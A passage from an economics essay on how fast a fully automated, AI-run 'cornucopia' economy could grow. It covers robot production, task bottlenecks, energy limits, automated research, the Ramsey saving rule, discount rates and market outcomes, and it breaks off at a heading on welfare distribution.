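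Robots would also start from a very low base. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025. Reaching a billion a year would take a 100,000-fold increase, or almost 17 doublings. That would take 38 years at 30% growth a year, or 17 years if output doubled every year. For robots to matter soon, their production has to grow much faster at first than any rate in Growiec and Prettner's simulations. Falling prices could help. Solar panel prices have dropped by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If robots followed the same pattern, the expansion would cut their price by about 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500.

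MacAskill and Moorhouse use examples from biology to illustrate the fastest growth that might be possible, though they do not claim that the economy would grow that fast. A population of fruit flies, which have brains, limbs and digestive systems, can double its total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in under two days. These examples show that complex machinery can copy itself quickly, but they are weak evidence about how fast industry could grow. Flies feed on organic matter that other organisms have made, whereas robots need refined metals and extremely intricate manufactured parts.

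They expect growth to accelerate, because a larger industrial base would run more AI, which would find better ways to produce things. Under Y = aK with a constant saving rate, growth would instead stay steady. Their estimates also concern physical production, which can grow faster than GDP. The estimates make growth of 20% to 30% conceivable for ordinary capital as well as for chips, provided that machines can reproduce the entire supply chain, which no existing industry comes close to doing.

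### A new kind of hardware

Growiec's framework includes one further case in which growth could become much faster. Once AI has made software plentiful, compute becomes the scarce input, and the reward for inventing something better rises. Growiec and colleagues represent such an invention by adding a term to the formula for hardware:

X = ζN + K + ωM

M is the quantity of the new hardware, and each unit of it can replace ω units of today's capital. "The Cornucopia Scenario" suggests quantum computing, nanotechnology, fusion power and much better solar cells as possible sources of the breakthrough. The new hardware has to be programmable, because if AI could not run on it, digital thinking would remain confined to the old chips and become scarce.

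In the February 2026 seminar talk, Growiec called this scenario "technological singularity" to distinguish it from the "accelerated growth" baseline. The new hardware gradually replaces today's compute, and long-run growth follows M.

The effect on growth depends on what M costs as well as on what it can do. The earlier example, with s = 0.5, a = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, gave growth of 15% a year. Suppose that a unit of new hardware does the work of ten units of the old and costs the same to build. Each unit then yields 4 units of output, and growth rises to 0.5 × 4 − 0.05, or 195% a year, which means a doubling about every four months. If the new hardware cost ten times as much, growth would stay at 15%, because a unit of saving would buy no more productive capacity than before. With c for the cost of a unit of M relative to a unit of K, and the same rate of wear, the long-run rate is

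s·a·ω/c − δ

Growiec and colleagues cite Hanson's suggestion of a new era of growth "with a doubling time measured in days, not years". In this example, even doubling every week would require hardware about 180 times as productive per dollar as today's.

The switch would take time, since M starts from almost nothing. If the new hardware initially supplied 1% of total capacity and grew at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, while the old grew at 25%, it would overtake the old after about six years. AI might also have to rewrite its own code for the new machines. If some essential tasks could not move to them, the old chips would remain the bottleneck and the second acceleration would not happen. Growiec and colleagues give no date or probability for this case, but say its likelihood depends on how far AI can improve itself and how hard the breakthrough is.

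Moore's Law gradually has the same effect as a rise in ω/c, because each unit of saving buys more capacity as computing power gets cheaper. The cornucopia model leaves this out by assuming that one unit of output always buys one unit of capital. If it instead bought 30% more capital of every kind each year, growth in the example would rise from 15% to 21% after one year, 29% after two and about 270% after ten. A steady growth rate of 20% to 30% therefore requires the improvements to stop or remain limited to part of the capital stock, unless the AI saves a smaller and smaller share of output.

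## Could the economy grow more slowly, or faster, than its machines?

Output grows at the same rate as the number of machines only if machines can do every essential task and output per machine, a, stays constant. It grows more slowly if some tasks still need people or if energy or land runs short, and faster if machines keep getting better.

### Tasks that still need people

In the earlier publisher example, ten human editors limited how many pages the company could finish, however fast its machines translated. Economists call a step like editing a weak link. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which assumes that every task is essential and that tasks are strong complements.

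Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each. Machines take over 95 of them and become so good that these tasks are effectively free. The other five still need people. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / share of tasks left)^(σ/(1 − σ)) = 20^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a factor of 3.6. The table shows how many times output grows at this and two higher elasticities.

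| σ | Machines twice as productive as the workers they replace | Ten times as productive | Unlimited | Unlimited, and displaced workers take up the last five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

With σ = 0.3, machines that are ten times as productive as people already bring almost all the possible gain. The 3.6-fold ceiling applies only if the 95 displaced workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. If each of them could learn one of those tasks, each task would have 20 workers and output could rise 72-fold. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, an economy growing by 25% a year would take 36 years to reach even the lower, 8,000-fold ceiling.

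The same formula gives small gains from automating large parts of today's economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and with σ = 0.3, making everything software does free would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited automation of half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of the economy by value, would raise output by less than a fifth. Once the economy nears such a ceiling, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

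Growiec replies that the ceiling disappears when machines take over the last essential task. Jones and Tonetti's model gives the same result, because output becomes proportional to capital (Y = aK) once every task is automated. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether and when the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people may still do work such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The cornucopia scenario rules out such gaps in automation by definition.

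Growth can also be fast before machines take over the last human task. If machines are plentiful and take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows at that fraction divided by (1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti start their main simulation with a fraction of 1.7% a year, for which the formula gives growth of 2.4%. Growth of 20% would require machines to take over 14% of the remaining tasks every year, which would leave 3% of today's human tasks after 25 years.

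New tasks could slow this down. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek warn that full automation may be further away than a count of today's tasks suggests, because new and often more complex work keeps appearing. But people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that had them all could do any new job a person could.

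Customers may still want a person for some services, such as childcare, sport or religious ceremonies, however capable machines become. Machines could still multiply, because building them doesn't require these services, but consumption could grow more slowly. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, while consumer goods still need both. If people and machines are complements in consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as human work becomes more productive. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 and machines have a weight of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as the machines, or about 8% a year when machines grow by 25%. The AI in the cornucopia scenario maximises the utility of consumption, so people in such an economy would gain much less than one would expect from its output.

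### How slowly the gains could arrive

Jones and Tonetti tested their theory on American history before simulating the future. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth came mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. (Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.)

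They then let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

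The historical figures rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. If automation in private business was only half as fast as these answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. An error of that size would make the dates in the simulations wrong, but the broad argument about weak links would still hold.

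Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19% a year when the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. This is close to the bottom of Growiec and Prettner's range. The figure is sensitive to the assumed population growth of 1% a year and to the strength of the feedback from growth to research. Jones and Tonetti put that strength at 0.95, and a strength of 1 would be enough for an explosion. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%.

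In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This delays the large gains, even if AI is already superhuman at many tasks.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of rapid growth in American data. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, the bottom of Growiec and Prettner's range. His central point was that cheap computing does not necessarily affect the whole economy, because people "cannot eat the electronic output". Growth takes off only if information can replace other inputs easily enough. Nordhaus proposed six tests.

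| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but at least a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive, but more than a century away |
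| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper, which would let the fastest-improving industries come to dominate growth. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, spending tended to shift towards goods whose prices rose. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that improve slowly take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

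The estimates of a century or more extend past trends, so they are useful if automation proceeds gradually but cannot account for a break such as the arrival of AI that can do research. Nordhaus acknowledged that superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than people invent new ones. The test of capital relative to output also suits the cornucopia model poorly, because under Y = aK that ratio is 1/a, which stays constant even while capital and output both grow by 30% a year.

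The best-known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's. As Jones and Tonetti report, he calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be at most 1% higher by the first estimate and about 7% by the second. Both calculations cover a single decade and focus on AI in production rather than in research. Growiec and Prettner use Acemoglu's result for the branch of their tree in which TAI does not arrive. His result is a reason to think cornucopia is not close, but it has little bearing on how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

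### Energy, materials and land

A fully automated economy would still need energy and raw materials. Growiec and Prettner list power supply, the quality of the electric grid, cooling and the limits to making chips smaller as possible constraints on AI. They argue that enough investment can remove or get round some of these, so they assume such shortages away. This assumption is reasonable for power stations and cables, because machines can build more of both, but not for anything whose total supply is fixed.

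Trammell and Korinek doubt that a shortage of natural resources will stop growth soon. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of total income, and this share is not rising noticeably. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so miners can extract more as long as enough energy is available.

A fixed resource can still slow growth under full automation. Suppose land has a weight of 5% in production and machines have 95%, with an elasticity of 1 between them. If technology does not improve, the 15% annual growth of capital in the earlier example falls to 10.9% after capital has grown a hundredfold, and to 7.6% after it has grown ten-thousandfold. Steady growth now requires better technology. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the weight of the fixed resource, so progress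 of 1% a year would sustain growth of 20%.

Their calculation assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land or energy. If machines and the scarce resource are instead strong complements, the resource eventually limits growth, as human work does in the weak-links model. The resource's low share of income today doesn't rule this out, since that share may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek still expect a long period of acceleration before such a limit takes hold.

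Energy limits suggest how long that period might last. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output, an economy growing by 20% a year would need all that sunlight after about 43 years, and one growing by 30% after about 28. To grow further, it would have to get much more out of each unit of energy or find energy elsewhere.

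Computing has become far more energy-efficient. Nordhaus compared ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, with a desktop from the 2010s and found that the energy needed per calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. The thermodynamic minimum mentioned earlier, set by Landauer's principle, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit of information erased at room temperature. Nordhaus's desktop used about 2.5 billion times as much for each calculation. If the energy per calculation kept halving every year and a half, it would reach that minimum in about 47 years, and sooner in practice, because one calculation erases many bits. Computing is also an unusually favourable case. Refining metal and moving freight, which a growing stock of robots needs in large amounts, have not become trillions of times as efficient.

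Physical limits are therefore a strong objection to growth at 20% to 30% continuing forever, though only a weak one to a few decades of it. The welfare formula for cornucopia covers an infinite future, so it assumes that these limits never apply.

### When machines improve machines

The economy could grow faster if machines keep improving, because a would then rise instead of staying constant. In the example with 15% growth, raising a by only 2% a year would increase the growth rate of capital to 28% after 25 years and 49% after 50. Growth can accelerate even more sharply if research also speeds up as the economy expands. In that case, called hyperbolic growth, the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. This is physically impossible, so economists interpret it as very rapid acceleration that continues until something outside the model stops it.

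Whether research can sustain this depends on two numbers. The first is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. This return can be well below 1 because easy discoveries come first. The second is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises the stock of machines, some of which then do research. If the product of the two numbers is above 1, each round of progress causes a bigger one.

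The table applies Trammell and Korinek's condition to three estimates they collect, assuming machines do all the research. Numbers above 1 mean explosive growth.

| Estimated return to research | People still limit production | Machines have a third of the weight in production | Machines have 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (whole economy) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 3/5 (whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12 |
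| 5 (semiconductors) | 5 | 7.5 | 100 |

In the last column, production is fully automated apart from a 5% weight for natural resources, and growth explodes under every estimate. If machines do only the research, growth explodes only under the estimate for semiconductors. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. Trammell and Korinek therefore disagree with Growiec and Prettner, who hold that fully automating research would be enough by itself to make growth explode.

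Automated research could still bring a large temporary boost to growth. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Some of the extra effort would be wasted if progress depended on experiments that must be done in sequence, or on data that only real economic activity can produce. In some growth models, competition also limits research, because a firm has little reason to invent something that a rival will soon make obsolete. This obstacle should not apply in cornucopia, because an AI that ran the whole economy for human benefit would not depend on the profit motive.

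Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to a network of industries. Better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can run more software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

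This is far sooner than the roughly 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, mainly because the two models start at different points. Davidson and colleagues assume that machines already do all software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti start from the economy of 2020 and automate it gradually. The six years therefore begin only after AI has overcome the obstacles that take up most of the 40 years.

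Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress in AI: 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are for AI progress, which could accelerate for some time before the rest of the economy did.

Growiec and his co-authors leave endless hardware improvement out of their baseline because they think physics rules it out. Growiec and Prettner also consider breakthroughs such as fusion power and quantum computing too speculative to include, so they keep to the historical pace of Moore's Law. But the argument from physics doesn't show that improvement will stop when TAI arrives, and Nordhaus's comparison suggests that computing still has decades of progress left. Constant growth of 20% to 30% is therefore more a cautious simplification than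 a prediction, at least for the first few decades.

A wider review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered the main arguments on both sides and found most unlikely to settle the matter. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The open questions included how strictly governments would regulate AI and how severe physical bottlenecks would be.

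### What the data show so far

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He based this on official data in which the estimate of the year's job gains was cut from 584,000 to 181,000, while output continued to grow at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson believes companies are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. This would fit the "J-curve" of earlier technologies, in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms reorganise and rises only later.

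A single year is weak evidence of a trend, and the calculation does not isolate the effect of AI. For direct evidence, Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that adopting language models had brought only modest improvements in productivity.

*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates Nordhaus's tests. It keeps three of the six and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. It compares each indicator with the range expected from its behaviour up to 2019. A value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, and a value in the next 15% as mild evidence. The July 2026 results were as follows.

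| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

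The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Both strong results continue trends that began long before current AI, and labour productivity has not broken from recent levels, despite the good figure for 2025.

We can't yet tell from these data which model is right, because the models make similar predictions for the present. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will automate every task and one that never will are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Trammell and Korinek point out that if growth takes off because AI automates research, conventional statistics may give almost no warning. Y = aK describes an economy after full automation, so today's growth rate isn't evidence for or against it. The data are some evidence against Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, in which growth is already above 4% in 2020, but Jones and Tonetti presented that simulation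 as an extreme case.

Two of the lab's neutral indicators come closest to a direct test of machine-led growth. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across its whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. In electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

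## What growth path would the AI choose?

The productivity of machines limits how fast a fully automated economy can grow, but the actual rate also depends on how much output goes into building more machines. In the cornucopia scenario, the AI chooses that amount to maximize total discounted utility.

### The trade-off between consuming and investing

Suppose the AI holds back one unit of consumption and invests it for a year. The new machines produce a units and lose δ to wear, so people can consume 1 + a − δ units at the end of the year. The net return on capital is therefore a − δ.

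Later units of consumption are worth less, partly because the AI discounts future utility at the rate ρ. People will also be richer by then, so an extra unit will add less to their utility. In the utility function that Growiec and Prettner use, an extra unit is worth C^(−θ). If consumption doubles, this value falls to about 35% of its previous level with θ = 1.5, and to 25% with θ = 2. If consumption grows at the rate g, the value falls at the rate θg.

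The AI gains by investing more as long as the return exceeds this loss of value. On the best path the two are equal:

a − δ = ρ + θg

This gives the growth rate the AI would choose:

g = (a − δ − ρ)/θ

Growth also equals s·a − δ, so the AI has to invest this share of output:

s = (g + δ)/a

In the earlier example, with a = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, society saved half its output and grew by 15% a year. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, the AI would instead choose to invest 66% of output, and the economy would grow by 21% a year.

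The first equation is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He also solved the case where the return on capital is constant, as it is under full automation.

The rule gives the growth rate of consumption but not its starting level. *Endogenous Growth Theory* (Ott and Deeken, 2011) shows that capital, output and consumption all have to grow at the same rate from the first day, so initial consumption is (a − δ − g) times the initial stock of machines. If the AI started consumption higher and kept the same growth rate, the machines would eventually run out. If it started lower, it would accumulate machines that never benefited anyone.

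When θ is below 1 and the return is high enough, there is no best path, because the AI can always improve a plan by postponing consumption further. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Economic Growth* points out that total utility can then be infinite, which leaves the problem without a proper answer. With θ = 0.7, the lowest value that Growiec and Prettner try, and a net return of 48%, ρ would have to exceed 14.4% for a best path to exist, but their highest value of ρ is 5%.

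### Two worked cases

Growiec and Prettner expect growth of up to 30% a year. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, the AI would choose 30% only if the net return on capital were 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.30, or 48%. If 10% of machines wear out each year, a would have to be 0.58, and the AI would invest (0.30 + 0.10)/0.58, or 69%, of output.

That leaves 31% of output for people to consume, compared with about 70% in the United States today. If total output stayed the same on the day of the takeover, consumption would fall by 56%. It would then grow by 30% a year and regain its old level after 2.7 years. To avoid any fall, output would have to jump 2.3-fold at once.

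In the second case, machines are as productive as capital is today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) puts the value of factories, roads and buildings at roughly three years of output, so a = 0.33. With 5% depreciation, the net return is 28%, which is the fastest this economy could grow even if the AI invested everything. The table shows what the AI would choose, again if people start out consuming 70% of output and output does not jump.

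| θ | ρ | Chosen growth | Share of output invested | Initial fall in consumption | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 27.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 19.5 |
| 1 | 3% | 25% | 91% | 87% | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 18.6% | 72% | 59% | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 16.7% | 66% | 51% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 14% | 57% | 39% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3% | 12.5% | 53% | 33% | 3.2 |

With the same hardware, growth can range from 12.5% to almost 28%, depending on the AI's patience and its dislike of uneven consumption. The hardware determines what growth is possible, and these preferences determine how much of it the AI chooses.

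The figure of 0.33 may be too high, because people do much of the work behind today's output, and in an automated economy some of the machines would have to replace them. If each machine produced only what capital earns today, about 39% of output, then a would be 0.13, and with θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3% the AI would choose growth of only about 3%. Growth of 20% or more therefore requires machines much more productive than today's capital is by itself.

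The initial falls in consumption are probably too large, at least for some people. The model has a single good that people can either eat or use as a machine, but a bakery cannot start making chips overnight. The model also treats humanity as one consumer, but halving everyone's consumption would kill people who live near subsistence. An AI that cared about survival would have to protect them and either take more from everyone else or invest less.

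### Growth that nobody chose

Growiec and Prettner write down the AI's problem but do not solve it. They take the growth rate from the history of computing and start consumption at today's level. They acknowledge that their framework cannot compute optimal growth rates, and argue that computing them would make the model much more complex without changing their main insights.

This shortcut leaves out the initial sacrifice. It also keeps growth the same when they vary θ, although an AI that dislikes uneven consumption more would choose slower growth. With ρ = 3%, it would choose 30% growth only at a net return of 33% if θ = 1, and 63% if θ = 2. Their results for a higher θ therefore reflect much more productive machines as well as a different attitude to consumption.

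In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, θ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Only the second matters for the choice of growth, because Cornucopia contains no risk. Yet they base their preferred values of θ, which are above 1, largely on estimates of individual risk aversion. These estimates are weak evidence about the growth an aligned AI should choose, since someone who refuses a gamble might still give up a lot for richer descendants. Growiec and Prettner note that a more general utility function could separate the two attitudes.

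Growth can stay steady while machines improve only if the AI saves less and less, which it would not want to do. If a rises by 2% a year from 0.33, with θ = 1.5, ρ = 3% and 5% depreciation, the consumption growth rate the AI chooses rises from 16.7% to 31% after 25 years. Trammell and Korinek show that growth keeps accelerating in this case unless people's dislike of uneven consumption increases fast enough as they get richer.

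Other models of AI do solve a planner's problem. In *GATE* (2025), a planner chooses how much to save while AI gradually automates tasks and technology is otherwise constant. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a climate model and calculates what share of its output the world should invest in AI. That share first falls, because ideas become harder to find, and later rises, as automation spreads and more income goes to capital. Under Y = aK, the best share is constant from the start, because automation is already complete and machines neither improve nor become less useful as they multiply.

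### How much should the future count?

Ramsey thought that a society should not discount future utility. He called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. This view is demanding. When Ramsey illustrated his own rule with made-up utilities, he found that a family with an income of £500 should save about £300.

Without discounting, total utility over an infinite future can be infinite, so the AI could not rank plans by their totals. Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far utility at each moment falls short of "bliss", the highest level that people can approach. This works in the cornucopia model when θ is above 1, because utility then has an upper limit. Whatever the return on capital, the AI would save 1/θ of the output left after replacing worn-out machines, or two thirds when θ is 1.5.

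Later economists found a deeper difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof that no measure of welfare over an infinite future can treat all generations equally, rise whenever one generation gains and none loses, and give similar values to similar futures. Anyone who rejects discounting therefore has to give up one of the last two conditions.

The risk of extinction is the least controversial reason to discount the future, since later generations may never exist. But it gives little support for a 3% rate in cornucopia, where AI poses no such risk. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity could expect to survive natural dangers for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred. Even an expected survival time of 3,000 years would justify a rate of only about 0.03%.

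The best-known dispute over discounting is about climate change. In 2006 the Stern Review, a British government report led by the economist Nicholas Stern, recommended strong and immediate cuts in emissions. It discounted future well-being at 0.1% a year, whereas William Nordhaus started at 3% and let the rate fall to about 1% over 300 years. *Accounting for well-being* (Dasgupta, 2006) reports that the Review put the damage from a ton of carbon at about $310 and Nordhaus at $13. When Nordhaus's model used Stern's discount rate, the estimate rose to about $150.

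Dasgupta accepted the rate of 0.1% but objected to the Review's θ of 1. With a 4% return on investment, these values imply that people should save 97.5% of GDP, which he called "patently absurd". He proposed considering a higher θ, which gives more weight to the fact that later generations will be richer. With θ = 2, the implied saving rate is 49%.

This objection matters for cornucopia because Dasgupta's calculation uses the same production function, Y = aK. The next table applies that calculation to the values of three climate economists, including William Cline, who wrote an early study of the subject. Saving here means the share of output that adds to capital after replacing worn-out machines. The figures for a 5% return come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and those for 28% are calculated with the same formulas.

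| Economist | θ | ρ | Saving at a 5% return | Saving at a 28% return | Growth at a 28% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 18.7% |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% | 89% | 25% |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 99.6% | 27.9% |

The discount rate has less effect on the share that the AI saves when the return is high. At a 5% return, the AI would save more than twice as much under Stern's discount rate as under Nordhaus's, but at a 28% return the two shares are fairly close and the choice of θ matters more. The discount rate would still affect how much the first generation consumes. With θ = 1, that generation would consume a thirtieth as much under Stern's rate as under Nordhaus's at either return.

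The discount rate matters more in cornucopia for another reason. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine is less useful than the last, which limits how much a patient society should save. Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, showed that the best long-run saving rate cannot exceed capital's share of income, typically about 30%. In Nordhaus's climate model, the best saving rate under Stern's values never exceeded 32%. In 2155 it was 26%, compared with 21% under Nordhaus's values.

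Smith therefore argued that critics who used Y = aK should have to defend it, since constant returns seemed especially implausible for physical capital. Full automation would justify the assumption, at least in theory, because when machines do all the work, capital's share is 100% and the limit disappears. Patience then affects the growth rate permanently. With a net return of 28% and θ = 1.5, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.1% reduces consumption for the first ten years. After 25 years people consume 34% more than they would have under the less patient AI, and after a century almost six times as much.

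Some economists would avoid the ethical argument by inferring the discount rate from how people behave in markets. Arrow et al. (1996), in *Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency*, call this the descriptive approach and contrast it with the prescriptive approach, which starts from ethics. A post on the economics website Econlib argues that a planner who departs from market rates gets unreliable conclusions. It adds that anyone who thinks those rates are too high should want more saving of every kind, not just more spending on the climate.

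The AI can't infer people's preferred growth path from market rates alone, because very different preferences fit the same data. Suppose that capital earns 5% and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. The Ramsey rule holds both with θ = 1 and ρ = 3.25% and with θ = 2 and ρ = 1.5%. At a net return of 28%, the first pair leads to growth of 25% and the second to 13%. An AI that learned its preferences from today's saving could match human behaviour perfectly and still choose almost twice as much growth as people would want.

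People may also want society to be more patient than they are themselves. Ramsey discounted the future in a private talk before he condemned the practice in print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk was about Ramsey's personal discount rate and the article about the rate for public decisions.

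### Would markets reach the same path?

Under certain conditions, competitive markets would produce the same growth without a planner. Acemoglu (2020), in *Economic Growth Lecture 9*, derives the formula g = (a − δ − ρ)/θ for a market economy in which output is proportional to capital. Firms compete to rent machines until the rent equals a, the output of one machine. Savers can lend money or own machines, so the interest rate must equal the net return on machines, a − δ. A household with the planner's preferences then faces the same trade-off as the planner and saves the same share of output.

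This result requires competitive markets, households that behave like a single representative household, and no externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction. Without externalities, investors receive the full benefit of their machines and bear the full cost. If rivals could copy new designs and investors received only three quarters of what their machines produced, growth in the second case would be 11% instead of 16.7%. If machines caused pollution that their owners did not pay for, investors would build too many.

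Real households also differ in patience. Suppose two families own the same number of machines, one discounts at 1% and the other at 5%, and both have θ = 1.5. With a net return of 28%, the patient family's wealth grows by 18% a year and the other's by 15.3%. After 50 years the patient family owns 3.8 times as much. Ramsey described a more extreme outcome, in which thrifty families reach bliss and improvident ones end up at subsistence because the interest rate settles between their discount rates. In the automated economy the interest rate stays above both discount rates, so both families keep getting richer. A planner that applied one discount rate to everyone would prevent this gap.

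The representative household also lives forever, or cares about its descendants as much as itself. Ramsey found that someone with a limited life saves less than an immortal community would. Trammell and Korinek cite models in which retirees with high discount rates own most of the capital, so a rise in capital's share of income could reduce saving. They also cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than those who live on wages, which suggests that saving could rise instead.

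Markets might also underfund the transition to full automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation while automation reduces their wages. If wages fall too early, automation can run short of funds before the economy reaches "breakaway", the point at which savings from machine income alone can pay for further automation. Automation can bring the economy closer to breakaway even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income from workers to the owners of machines.

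A planner does not face this problem, since it can invest output no matter who would have received it. In a market, growth depends on how much the owners choose to save. If they saved 40% of machine income in the second case, the fully automated economy would grow by 8.2% a year, about half the rate the AI would choose.

Expectations can make the two paths differ even before automation begins. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households do not know when TAI will arrive and save strategically in advance, which makes the interest rate differ from the return on capital. The market result for Y = aK relies on savers earning the same from both.

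## Whose welfare would the AI maximise, and is consumption the right measure?

The growth calculations so far treat humanity as a single consumer. An AI that ran the whole economy would also have to decide how much each person gets and, if it could influence births, how many people there are. Growiec and Prettner consider three objectives it might have and name them after philosophers.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | μ | ν |
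|---|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | Total welfare, which depends on how well people live and how many there are | 1 | 1 |
| Millian | Average welfare | 1 | 0 |
| Rawlsian | The consumption of the worst-off person | Towards −∞ | 0 |

The last two columns give the settings that produce each case in a general formula. Without discounting and extinction risk, welfare at any moment is

N^ν · u([c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ))

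N is the number of people, and c₁, c₂ and so on are their individual consumption levels. The population parameter ν sets how much weight population size gets. The inequality parameter μ is at most 1, and lower values mean stronger aversion to inequality.

### Would an averaging AI ignore distribution?

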